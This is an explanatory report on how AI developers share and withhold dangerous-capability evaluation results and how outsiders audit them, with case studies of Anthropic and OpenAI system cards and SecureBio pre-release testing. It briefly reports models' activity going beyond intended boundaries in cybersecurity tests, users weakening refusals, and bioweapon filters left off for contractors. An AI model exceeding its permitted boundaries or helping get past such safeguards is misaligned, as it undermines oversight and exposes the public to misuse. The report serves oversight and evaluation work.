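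The danger also depends on who is likely to misuse the result. Lewis and colleagues reason that a few sophisticated groups would probably discover an obvious hazard themselves, so publishing it adds little risk and helps defenders. But many unskilled people might never discover it, and publicity would remove that obstacle for them. By this logic, developers should be especially careful about publicising easily found weaknesses that matter for their lower thresholds, which concern novices.

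A developer that withholds a detail can still release it later, but publication can't be undone. This is a good reason to delay publishing an unfixed vulnerability. The case for delaying the rest of a report is weaker, because the public may be using the model in the meantime. By the time critics see the evidence, the developer may have replaced the model, leaving little reason for anyone to correct any errors they find.

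Publishing a benchmark's questions can spoil the test, because later models may learn the answers during training. In the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for a network of government bodies that evaluate AI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that evaluators always keep some questions hidden and compare scores on the hidden and published questions to detect contamination. The institute thinks evaluators would have to hide a large proportion of the questions to reduce the problem substantially, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material.

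If test questions leak into a model's training data, a test of dangerous abilities will usually make the model look more dangerous than it is. That error is on the cautious side, but it means the test can no longer rule an ability out. This risk justifies withholding most of the questions, but it is no reason to withhold the score, the number of questions, the human baseline or the threshold.

Sharing details only with governments and selected experts would bring much of the benefit of scrutiny at less risk than publishing them. For models of how AI might cause harm, participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted developers to share general insights widely and reserve detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. But a small group can miss things, and its members may depend on the developer for access. Experts who have read the same confidential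 evidence can also disagree, as those on the influenza board did. If the board had published only the majority's conclusion, nobody outside would have known that a third of the voting members objected. Reviewers who vouch for withheld details should therefore disclose any dissent.

**The developer knows best what is dangerous about its model, but it also has reasons for secrecy that have nothing to do with safety.** Bostrom observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders are often right to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. The Forum lists "proprietary concerns" alongside misuse and attention hazards as reasons to keep training data private, and it allows developers to restrict detailed methods that are either too sensitive or proprietary.

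Participants in the workshop on risk modelling warned that, without legal protection, organisations may also have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone understand a risk. A company might reasonably worry that a candid remark about a model's weaknesses would be used against it in a lawsuit.

Commercial secrecy can be legitimate, since a company might not pay for an expensive private test if it had to give the test to its rivals. It becomes a problem when a company describes a trade secret as a safety measure, because critics are then reluctant to press for disclosure. Developers could label each redaction with its reason, especially as California's law allows redactions on both grounds. An outside reviewer who had seen the redacted passage could confirm the label without revealing the contents.

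### The case for publishing

Publishing a risky result can give defenders time to prepare. Zhang and colleagues made this argument when they published their finding that models greatly improved novices' results on computer-based biology tasks. They acknowledged that the paper created an attention hazard, but argued that hiding the evidence would obscure a fast-changing risk and slow the development of training, access controls and better policy. They reported aggregated results and left out operational detail.

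Developers can warn the relevant defenders privately, which works when a few organisations can solve the problem. It works less well when legislators have to pass a law or thousands of laboratories have to change their habits, since they need evidence they can cite and discuss.

A recent announcement about cryptography was a test of partial warnings. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They argued that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

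The announcement told organisations to move faster to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. But public warnings had begun days earlier, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting messages rattled markets. People who hear that a danger exists but not what it is may imagine something worse. A vague biological warning could cause similar alarm with less benefit, because the public has nothing comparable to the newer standards to switch to.

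**Publicity can deter misuse.** In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked efforts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons (ABC7, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). Someone who reads this could plausibly conclude that the company is watching and decide not to try. But the announcement alone is not evidence that anyone did, and a determined person might switch to a model that nobody monitors. The argument also applies mainly to reports about safeguards, because a report that a model outperforms virologists may encourage an attacker.

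**Publishing details helps outsiders find errors.** More readers bring more kinds of expertise, which Reed and colleagues argue could help evaluators improve their methods. Critics have already used public details to question Anthropic's fivefold threshold and to show how an answer format hid o3's progress.

Secrecy can also delay the discovery that a hazard is smaller than it seemed. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who withheld data about a discovery because they believed existing treatments would not work against it. When other laboratories eventually examined samples, they found a treatment that did work. Restricting access also limited how many groups could have looked for a remedy if one had been needed.

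Exact replication would require the most dangerous materials, including the full questions, the prompts and a model without safeguards. This is the strongest objection to disclosure, but much useful criticism requires less. A reader does not need to see the hazardous questions to notice that a trial was too small or a threshold was unattainable.

Disclosing only a model's score, such as 56% on a troubleshooting test, seems to add very little risk, because an attacker still has to know what to ask, get an answer past the safeguards and carry it out. A series of scores adds some risk because it shows which models are improving fastest, and that could matter for an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

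A score is also of little use without a human baseline, the answer format and some account of elicitation. The baseline and format are about as harmless as the score, so developers have little reason to withhold them. Deciding whether to publish elicitation methods and threat models is harder, because these are among the most useful details for a critic and potentially for an attacker.

### Selective disclosure

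The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators are as transparent as possible by default but withhold sensitive details when sharing them could enable misuse, compromise safety or invalidate the test. At a minimum, they should explain the purpose, the method, the system tested, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. They should disclose less to the public than to trusted bodies such as governments, and give developers the detailed findings they need to fix a model.

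The institute also suggests that an evaluator who withholds a hazardous set of questions could instead publish how it wrote and checked them, summary information about the set and perhaps some harmless synthetic examples. Wren's developer, for instance, could state that three pastry chefs wrote 80 questions and independently checked the answers, then show a sample question about an ordinary sponge.

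These recommendations resemble the Forum's tiers but start from the opposite default. The Canadian institute wants a reason before withholding information, while the Forum wants high confidence that information is safe before sharing it more widely. The difference matters most when nobody is sure whether sharing is safe, as with elicitation. The Canadian institute asks evaluators to report settings and prompts that could affect the results, except details that would help someone misuse the model. The Forum would generally share only a high-level account outside trusted networks. The Canadian default seems better for ordinary settings such as reasoning effort, which readers need and an attacker could easily guess. The Forum's caution is easier to justify for a new technique that greatly increases a model's dangerous abilities.

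Governments have not settled the matter either. The Canadian institute wrote for a network of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. UK AISI, which coordinates the network, reported in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that there was agreement that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. But members and companies had not agreed on what evaluators should share when openness might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. They also disagreed about how flexible a reporting template should be.

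In July 2026 the network met in Seoul as it completed its first guidance on best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice on setting objectives, comparing results, eliciting capabilities and keeping records. The Canadian post separately addresses what to withhold, so it is one member's answer to the open question. An evaluator who follows it still has to decide which details are too dangerous to publish.

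## Auditing a published result from outside

When a developer keeps some of its evidence private, readers still have to decide whether to believe its conclusions. Outsiders can check a conclusion in four main ways, each requiring more access than the last.

In a *conclusion check*, a reader accepts the published evidence as true and asks whether the conclusion follows from it. In a *rerun*, someone repeats a public benchmark on the same model and compares the scores. In an *evidence review*, the developer shows an outside reviewer unpublished material, such as full results or transcripts. In a *process audit*, the auditor examines the company itself, including how staff reached the decision and whether the safeguards work where the company believes they do.

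| Kind of audit | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion check | Weak reasoning, small samples, missing comparisons | False or selectively reported evidence |
| Rerun | A misreported score, or one that depends on an undisclosed setting | Whether the test measures anything dangerous; results from trials and expert panels |
| Evidence review | Mistakes in how the developer summarised its evidence; unfavourable results it left out | Evidence that the developer did not share or did not know mattered |
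| Process audit | Safeguards that do not work as described; flaws in how the company makes decisions | Careful deception; anything that changes after the audit |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define auditing as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor also compares the company's systems and practices with relevant standards. A conclusion check or a rerun would not count as an audit under this definition.

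Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. The levels depend largely on how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, with more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader review of risks across the company.

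AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, so auditors today must assume some honesty from the company. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

### A conclusion check on Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, a group of outside readers reviewed the chemical and biological evidence in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They had only the public text. They agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but they objected to the small number of experts, the model's computing budget in one test and the lack of third-party review.

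Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the experience of people who worked with the model. They found that it rarely produced original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, presented guesses as firm estimates and sometimes misrepresented the papers it cited. Anthropic argued that a model with these faults could not replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic also used automated tests, but considers them insufficient for a decision about models this capable.

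The outside readers thought that fewer than ten experts might have taken part, with only three assessing chemistry. The experts rated the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two of the chemists gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The chemists' median was therefore 3 and their mean 2, so the choice of average changes how helpful the model appears. The biologists' median was 2.

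No expert gave the model a 4, but a small panel could easily miss a view that many experts hold. Suppose the panel is a random sample of qualified people who judge independently. Even if 28% of qualified people would give the model a 4, a panel of nine would include none of them about one time in 20. A panel of three would miss them about as often even if 63% would give it a 4. The written comments add information beyond the ratings, since people in several exercises described similar faults.

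### How much did the model have to work with?

The objection about computing concerns a test from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The person or model taking the test gets a set of RNA sequences, each with a measured score, but is not told what the score measures. The task is to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno has given the test to 57 people since 2018.

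The outside readers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the resources of Mythos 5.1. They based this on the time and token limits in the system card and on their own figures for pay and prices. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

| | Human participant | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Two to three hours | Two hours of tool use, one million tokens and a graphics processor |
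| Price | $150 to $250 an hour, the readers' figure for what Anthropic pays such scientists | $50 per million tokens |
| Cost of a full attempt | $300 to $750 | $50, plus the processor |

These figures give a ratio of 6 to 15. The outside readers did not show how they arrived at 2 to 10, though they may have allowed for participants who finished early or earned less.

Cost is also only one way to compare the two. The time limits were similar, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, far more than a person could read in three hours. Whether a larger budget would have raised the model's score is what matters for elicitation, so the outside readers asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with more computing or to justify the limit it chose.

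In the system card's second version of the test, models had 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. This is consistent with the suspicion that the original budget was too small, but the graded reports could also explain the improvement. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by running the test with the larger budget and no reports.

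A reader cannot verify how long the participants worked or what they would have earned. The system card also does not disclose how many tokens Mythos 5.1 used in its eight attempts. If the model usually used far fewer than a million, a higher limit might have made no difference.

Even if the budget was too small, that does little to undermine Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2. Mythos 5.1 already scored above the 90th percentile of human participants on prediction, and Anthropic concluded that it matched top performers in the US labour market. Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2, so a higher score would not necessarily have changed the decision. The size of the expert panel matters more because the decision depended on what the experts found.

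### Who checked the conclusion, and what else the text reveals

Outside organisations contributed to much of Anthropic's testing. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop tests, Dyno graded results and Frontier Design Group collaborated on a team exercise. But Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of its overall conclusion on chemical and biological risk, although it gave outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess some other risks, such as those from autonomous behaviour. The outside readers found this difference in treatment highly concerning, especially because Anthropic's case relied on subjective judgements and the company was less confident in it than before.

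The system card has two more weaknesses. The first is that the people who tested the model by hand generally used an earlier version without the usual refusals. Anthropic suspects that the faults they found were more pronounced in that version than in the released one, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. It saw similar faults in the released model but did not measure the difference. Since those faults are the main reason for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, the choice of version could matter a good deal.

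The team exercise also gives some support to the opposite conclusion. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which submissions were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with Frontier Design Group that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise.

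CB-2 is about whether a model can replace scarce expertise, so this result deserves more attention than Anthropic gives it in its conclusions. It does not show that Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold, because five teams is a very small sample and a specialist with a PhD is much easier to find than one of the few world leaders Anthropic has in mind. On the public evidence, Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross the threshold, which is close to Anthropic's own hedged judgement.

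### Rerunning a benchmark

A conclusion check cannot reveal a wrong score. If a developer reports 58% and several outsiders get 40% with the same model, questions and settings, something is wrong with at least one of the tests. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, as Anthropic's results on SecureBio's virology test show.

Anthropic recently updated its software for running that test. After the update, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order although neither model had changed. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. An outsider whose score differs from the published one by three or four points therefore has little reason to suspect misreporting.

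An outsider also needs the version of the model that produced the published scores. Anthropic took several of its scores on known biological weapons from the earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals. The public can use only Fable 5.1, and a virology test on it could measure its safeguards more than the model's knowledge. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1, but not the version without refusals.

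Outsiders can also check only part of the evidence by rerunning tests. Much of the evidence for Mythos 5.1 came from expert panels, a team exercise and tests built on unpublished data. A successful rerun of the virology test would confirm one number that had little influence on the CB-2 decision.

### Reviewing unpublished evidence

The best-documented evidence review of an Anthropic risk report concerns automated research, not biology. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the section making this argument, with access to some non-public material.

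METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey was poorly framed, with too small a sample and answer options that were too coarse. It had also found in its own research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

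The review also found a factual error in the survey summary, where Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a negative answer. Readers who see only a summary are unlikely to catch such a mistake because they cannot check the summary against the individual responses.

If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field. In biology too, a reviewer can believe that a model is below a threshold and still find that the developer has not shown it. Reporting only that the reviewer agrees would hide the second finding.

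METR published its original review along with an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. It recommended reading the original and explained the differences in an appendix. In the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Publishing both versions lets readers see what changed after the developer responded.

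The outside readers of the Mythos 5.1 system card want, at a minimum, a third party to see all the non-public data behind the risk decision for every major release, get answers to follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. They cite SecureBio's report on one of Anthropic's recent risk reports when they describe this minimum.

The terms of a review matter as much as the reviewer's access. SecureBio's general rules for assessing models let developers identify confidential business information for redaction, but not remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also commits to disclosing whether redactions materially affect its conclusions, and it refuses funding that depends on the results. These rules would work equally well for a review of a risk report. SecureBio would still have a conflict of interest, because it helped create several of the tests that Anthropic uses. Anthropic could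 reduce this conflict by adding a reviewer who had no part in designing those tests.

### The missing filters

An evidence review can still fail if the company does not know that a piece of evidence matters. Something like this happened with Anthropic's biological filters, which block requests for help with weapons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and listed the filters among its protections.

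Anthropic uses outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on the platforms these contractors used from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers Anthropic worries about.

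Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations did not reach a reviewer. It acknowledged that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

A conclusion check could not have found the gap, because it would have relied on Anthropic's list of protections. A rerun would have tested only the model, and an evidence review would probably have covered only the documents Anthropic thought relevant. A process auditor could have asked for a list of every way people reach the company's models, then sent a harmless test request through each one to see whether the filter responded. Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing a whole company instead of a single model because of problems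 like this.

After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything that people had typed during the affected period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from exercises in which contractors were deliberately testing the model with harmful requests.
- 62 came from neither group.

Staff read all 62 conversations in the last group and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

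That is reassuring, but Anthropic carried out the whole investigation with its own model and staff. The result depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. An outside auditor could estimate that number by reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. The sample of 30 is also small. If nearly one in ten of the 378 exercise conversations had been genuine misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20.

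Anthropic also disclosed that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. One of the models, Claude Mythos Preview, ran without biological filters for about two weeks of the period when they had access. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The company concluded from the filter gap that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues" it did not know about.

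Other developers may have similar gaps, but according to The Next Web, none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's disclosure of a failure doesn't by itself show that it is less safe than they are, since a company that never looked for failures would have none to report.

### What remains hard to check

Some results are difficult to verify even for an auditor with good access. Dyno does not publish its sequences, and SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself and gives developers only summary scores on its private tests. These precautions against leaked answers make the scores more trustworthy measures of ability, but also stop readers from judging the quality of the questions. An auditor needs the owner's permission to inspect private questions, and the owner is often not the developer.

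Model versions disappear as well. Anthropic tests several versions during training, and the one its experts used for Mythos 5.1 was never public. Once a developer deletes or stops running such a version, nobody can repeat the test exactly. Developers could keep tested versions available to auditors for a fixed period. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit should state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that they should lapse when those conditions change. An audit of Mythos 5.1 would not automatically apply to Mythos 5.2.

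An auditor cannot rerun expert judgement as they would a benchmark. A new panel would ask different questions and, judging by the chemists' scores of 3, 3 and 0, might reach a different verdict. The auditor could ask other experts to rate the original transcripts without seeing the first scores. Close agreement would show that the ratings did not depend much on who gave them, but not whether better questions would have revealed more of the model's capabilities.

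Redaction can also prevent readers from judging how important the missing material is. In its February report, Anthropic redacted both the title and the contents of an appendix, so the public knows only that the appendix exists. In the August report, it fully redacted one incident involving its models' behaviour. Anthropic had asked Mythos 5 to check the draft of that report against internal messages, documents and code. In its review, Mythos 5 ranked the incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account.

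Anthropic published this criticism and two others, and called them fair. Readers learned from the criticism that the redaction mattered, which they could not have worked out themselves. But a company's own model, working for 24 minutes on a draft about models like itself, is no substitute for an independent reviewer. The model acknowledged this conflict of interest in its review.

### Who can demand an audit

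Developers usually decide whether an outsider sees their private evidence. Brundage and colleagues note that such access typically depends on individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A company could invite a reviewer to examine only its strongest section.

Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external reviews of its risk reports, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This wording allows for delay and does not promise a review of any particular report.

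The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to help keep the company to its public-benefit mission, can now demand an external review of a risk report. It had not done so when the August 2026 report came out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recommends that it do so next time at the latest. The filter gap is a good reason for a review, because Anthropic itself suspects there are other failures it has not found.

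If the Trust demanded a review, Anthropic could no longer choose whether to have one, but how much the review could find would still depend on its terms. If Anthropic chose the reviewer and supplied only the documents behind its report, the review could catch another miscounted survey answer but might miss another unfiltered platform. To look for such a platform, the Trust would have to ask for access to the company's systems and staff, and let the reviewer decide where to look.

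## Independent testing before release

In a pre-release test, an outside organisation works with the model itself, usually using its own tests, and can form a view before the public gets access. A reviewer of a risk report instead starts with evidence the developer selected and a conclusion the developer has already reached. SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models are the best-documented examples in biology, because both organisations have published accounts of them.

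### From access to publication

The developer first gives the evaluator a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model from late in its development. For capability tests, the developer often switches off the filters, but the model may still refuse because developers also train models to refuse. Some evaluators therefore get another version without that training, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only" and SecureBio calls "railfree".

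Testing is riskier when a model's safeguards are weaker. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had identified cybersecurity tests in which its models' activity went beyond the intended boundaries. Developers have good reason to attach security conditions when they give testers access to models with weaker safeguards.

The evaluator has access to the model for a fixed period, which may be only a week. It then sends its write-up to the developer, which checks it for confidential information and factual errors. The developer usually summarises the findings in its system card, and the evaluator may publish a report of its own.

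Private contracts set most of these terms, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes some of them. Evaluators need OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and they must treat as confidential the outputs of any model version that is not public by the planned publication date. A version without refusals is normally never released, so results from it would stay confidential after the launch unless OpenAI agreed otherwise. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy and tries to enable publication, but the quoted clause does not limit it to those two grounds for refusing.

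### AEF-1 and SecureBio's principles

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. *AI Evaluator Forum*, a launch invitation from the San Francisco non-profit research lab Transluce, lists speakers from METR, RAND and SecureBio, among others. SecureBio helped develop the Forum's standard, AEF-1, and in July 2026 published principles that explain how it meets the standard and what more it does.

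In the table, the first six rules are how SecureBio carries out AEF-1, and the last three are its own additions.

| Rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Test a version as close as possible to the one for release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards | Results that describe a different product from the one people will use |
| Ask for a version without filters or trained refusals | Mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability |
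| Disclose the versions tested, the access period and any shortfall in access | Readers taking a hurried or partial test for a thorough one |
| Disclose funding, and never accept money that depends on the results | Financial pressure to reach a reassuring conclusion |
| Choose the methods, and keep control of the analysis and the write-up | A developer steering the evaluator towards easy tests or mild wording |
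| Withhold hazardous or proprietary material but never unfavourable results, and state whether the redactions affect the conclusions | Publishing something dangerous, or using confidentiality to hide bad news |
| Hold back some test items from everyone outside SecureBio | Scores inflated by leaked answers |
| Give developers summary scores only | A developer tuning its model to particular tasks |
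| Publish a separate report or statement where disclosure is appropriate, and correct it if necessary | A developer quoting the findings out of context |

SecureBio decides for itself what is hazardous. It checks whether the material is among the prompts recommended for refusal in its own benchmark, BioTIER, or it consults academics, civil society and governments.

The redaction rule is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published contract terms. SecureBio does not let developers remove bad results, but the quoted clause lets OpenAI withhold approval for a whole publication. If SecureBio has signed similar terms, its principles do not bind OpenAI. SecureBio could refuse to work with a company that blocked a report, or announce that it had been unable to publish, but it could not lawfully release the findings.

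SecureBio regularly compares models' scores on the private and shared items to detect leaked answers, much as the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes. This check is less sensitive when the private set is small. With 50 private items, a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. SecureBio also plants recognisable strings of text in its tests to find leaked copies, and its terms forbid developers to train on any part of the tests. The questions must still be sent to a model on the developer's servers, so keeping them secret depends on contracts unless the evaluator has some technical protection.

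A summary score alone gives a developer little help in designing filters. A developer that learns only that its model scored 60% cannot tell which hazardous subjects the model knows best. SecureBio can, however, tell the developer privately about a specific weakness, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What SecureBio found in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters off, and reports scores for the later one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers OpenAI's next flagship model. Both assessments combined question sets, agentic tasks and open conversations with specialists.

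| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 2 to 9 April 2026 | Before a limited release on 26 June 2026 |
| Main versions tested | Two checkpoints that could still refuse | A launch candidate, and a version of it without trained refusals |
| Practical virology | 52.0% | About 54% |
| Practical molecular biology | 56.2% | About 60% |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 64.7% | 68.4% for the best version, according to OpenAI |
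| Rare specialist knowledge | 53.2% | About 68% |
| Agentic tasks | Strong, but no clear advance on other leading models | Strong, with the best results so far on several |
| Models for comparison | Leading closed and open-weight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Earlier models, including GPT-5.5 |
| Limits | Many refusals on agentic tasks; no systematic attempt to bypass the safeguards | The launch candidate refused some tasks; the model's judgement was limited and it still needed human input |

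Both models outscored the human experts on all four sets of questions. The comparison is slightly imprecise because many experts answered only some of the questions. One expert beat GPT-5.5 on the rare-knowledge set but answered only two questions.

Refusals complicated the comparison between models. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the rare-knowledge questions it answered, ahead of GPT-5.5. But it refused about 16% of the set, and counting those refusals as wrong answers would lower its score to about 48%, behind GPT-5.5. Neither method is clearly right, because nobody knows how GPT-5.4 would have done on the questions it refused. In the most extreme case, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on human pathogens, so its high score there is based on less than a tenth of them.

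Refusals interfered more with agentic tasks. GPT-5.5 refused so much of a protein-design exercise that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its ability. SecureBio's principles call for a version without trained refusals, but its report on GPT-5.5 describes only checkpoints that had them. SecureBio did get such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it set a new record on a task about screening DNA orders that the launch candidate refused to do.

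Three scientists with 36 years of combined laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with GPT-5.5. They found that it usually kept to general advice on risky subjects, which is probably of limited use to novices but could still help experienced people plan. The specialists who questioned GPT-5.6 Sol thought it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks. These are informed opinions, because SecureBio did not run an uplift study.

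SecureBio tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol after the limited release. The model answered 99% of the harmless prompts in BioTIER and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refused over 90%. Only trusted organisations had access at that stage, so the refusal rate may not apply to the safeguards in the later public release.

### Two accounts of the same tests

OpenAI summarised SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 in its system card but left out all of SecureBio's scores. It repeated almost word for word SecureBio's most worrying conclusion, that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". It also disclosed that SecureBio had not systematically tested whether someone could bypass the safeguards.

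The two accounts differ on how well the model refused harmful prompts. OpenAI wrote that the checkpoints had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model. SecureBio described their behaviour as "consistent with" earlier models such as GPT-5.4, and added that users could sometimes weaken a refusal and that some refusals still contained part of a useful answer. OpenAI left out both points. It may have worked from an earlier draft, but SecureBio's published report does not support the word "stronger". The checkpoint tested on BioTIER refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but SecureBio drew no conclusion from this because GPT-5.4's result reflected filters that were off for GPT-5.5.

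The system card alone therefore gives a more favorable impression of the refusals than SecureBio's report does. The discrepancy is small, but separate reports are meant to expose discrepancies of this kind.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol was more informative. OpenAI published scores for all four sets of questions and wrote that the model could provide "substantial uplift to some actors", including laboratory experts with little computing experience. This wording is, if anything, stronger than the "meaningful expert uplift" in SecureBio's public summary, so developers do not always soften what evaluators tell them.

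On a test of whether models can rebuild published biological AI tools, OpenAI reported 85% for a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals and 82% for GPT-5.5. SecureBio's summary gives 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently for the launch candidate, which thus seems to have done no better than GPT-5.5.

The other comparison concerns rare specialist knowledge. SecureBio published a score of 53.2% for GPT-5.5 in April, but the figure had risen to 59.7% by the time of the GPT-5.6 tests. The change may reflect a different set-up or a new test of the released model, which OpenAI said in the GPT-5.5 card that SecureBio was planning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 9 points above the later figure and about 15 points above the April one.

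The system card also allows a rare cross-check. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% when OpenAI tested it on 350 of SecureBio's virology questions, and about 54% when SecureBio ran its own standard set of 322. The similar scores make misreporting or a serious technical fault unlikely. But since SecureBio wrote both sets of questions, the agreement does not show that the questions measure the right thing.

### What government institutes publish

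The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GPT-5.5 for biological capabilities before release. OpenAI gave it a checkpoint representative of the launch version and another that refused less often. CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to examine whether the models could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. According to OpenAI, CAISI found no sign of "a broad increase" in such capabilities relative to a helpful-only version of GPT-5.

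OpenAI's account of this work is two short paragraphs long and omits the number of scenarios and experts, the scoring method and the length of access. The wording also does not rule out an increase in some narrower area, and the comparison is with GPT-5 rather than a more recent OpenAI model. CAISI's finding does not contradict SecureBio's higher scores, because a model can know more than its predecessors without giving experts much more help in a particular scenario. But outsiders cannot tell how the two results are related.

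The UK AI Security Institute has published even less about the biological capabilities of these models. OpenAI's chapters on the capabilities of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol describe the institute's work in detail, but only on cybersecurity. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.0% on expert-level tasks, with a margin of 9.8 points, and completed one simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts. The chapter on GPT-5.6's biological capabilities mentions no government tests, though either government may have tested the model without publishing anything.

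Secrecy is easier to justify here than elsewhere in model reports. Governments, unlike SecureBio, can build scenarios from classified knowledge of what hostile groups are trying to do, and publishing those scenarios could reveal it. CAISI could still publish the rating scale and the number of scenarios and experts, as OpenAI could have done for its two pandemic specialists.

AISI, the British institute, sees independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses and a way to check companies' claims. It has argued that the science is too young for them to give confident assurances of safety, so even a detailed government report would not certify that a system is safe.

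### What developers want from outside testers

The Frontier Model Forum set out its member companies' view in a report in August 2025. It distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment:

- *Confirmation* checks the developer's own work, by repeating tests or by reviewing its methods and reasoning. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is an example.
- *Robustness* assessments use the evaluator's own methods, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5.
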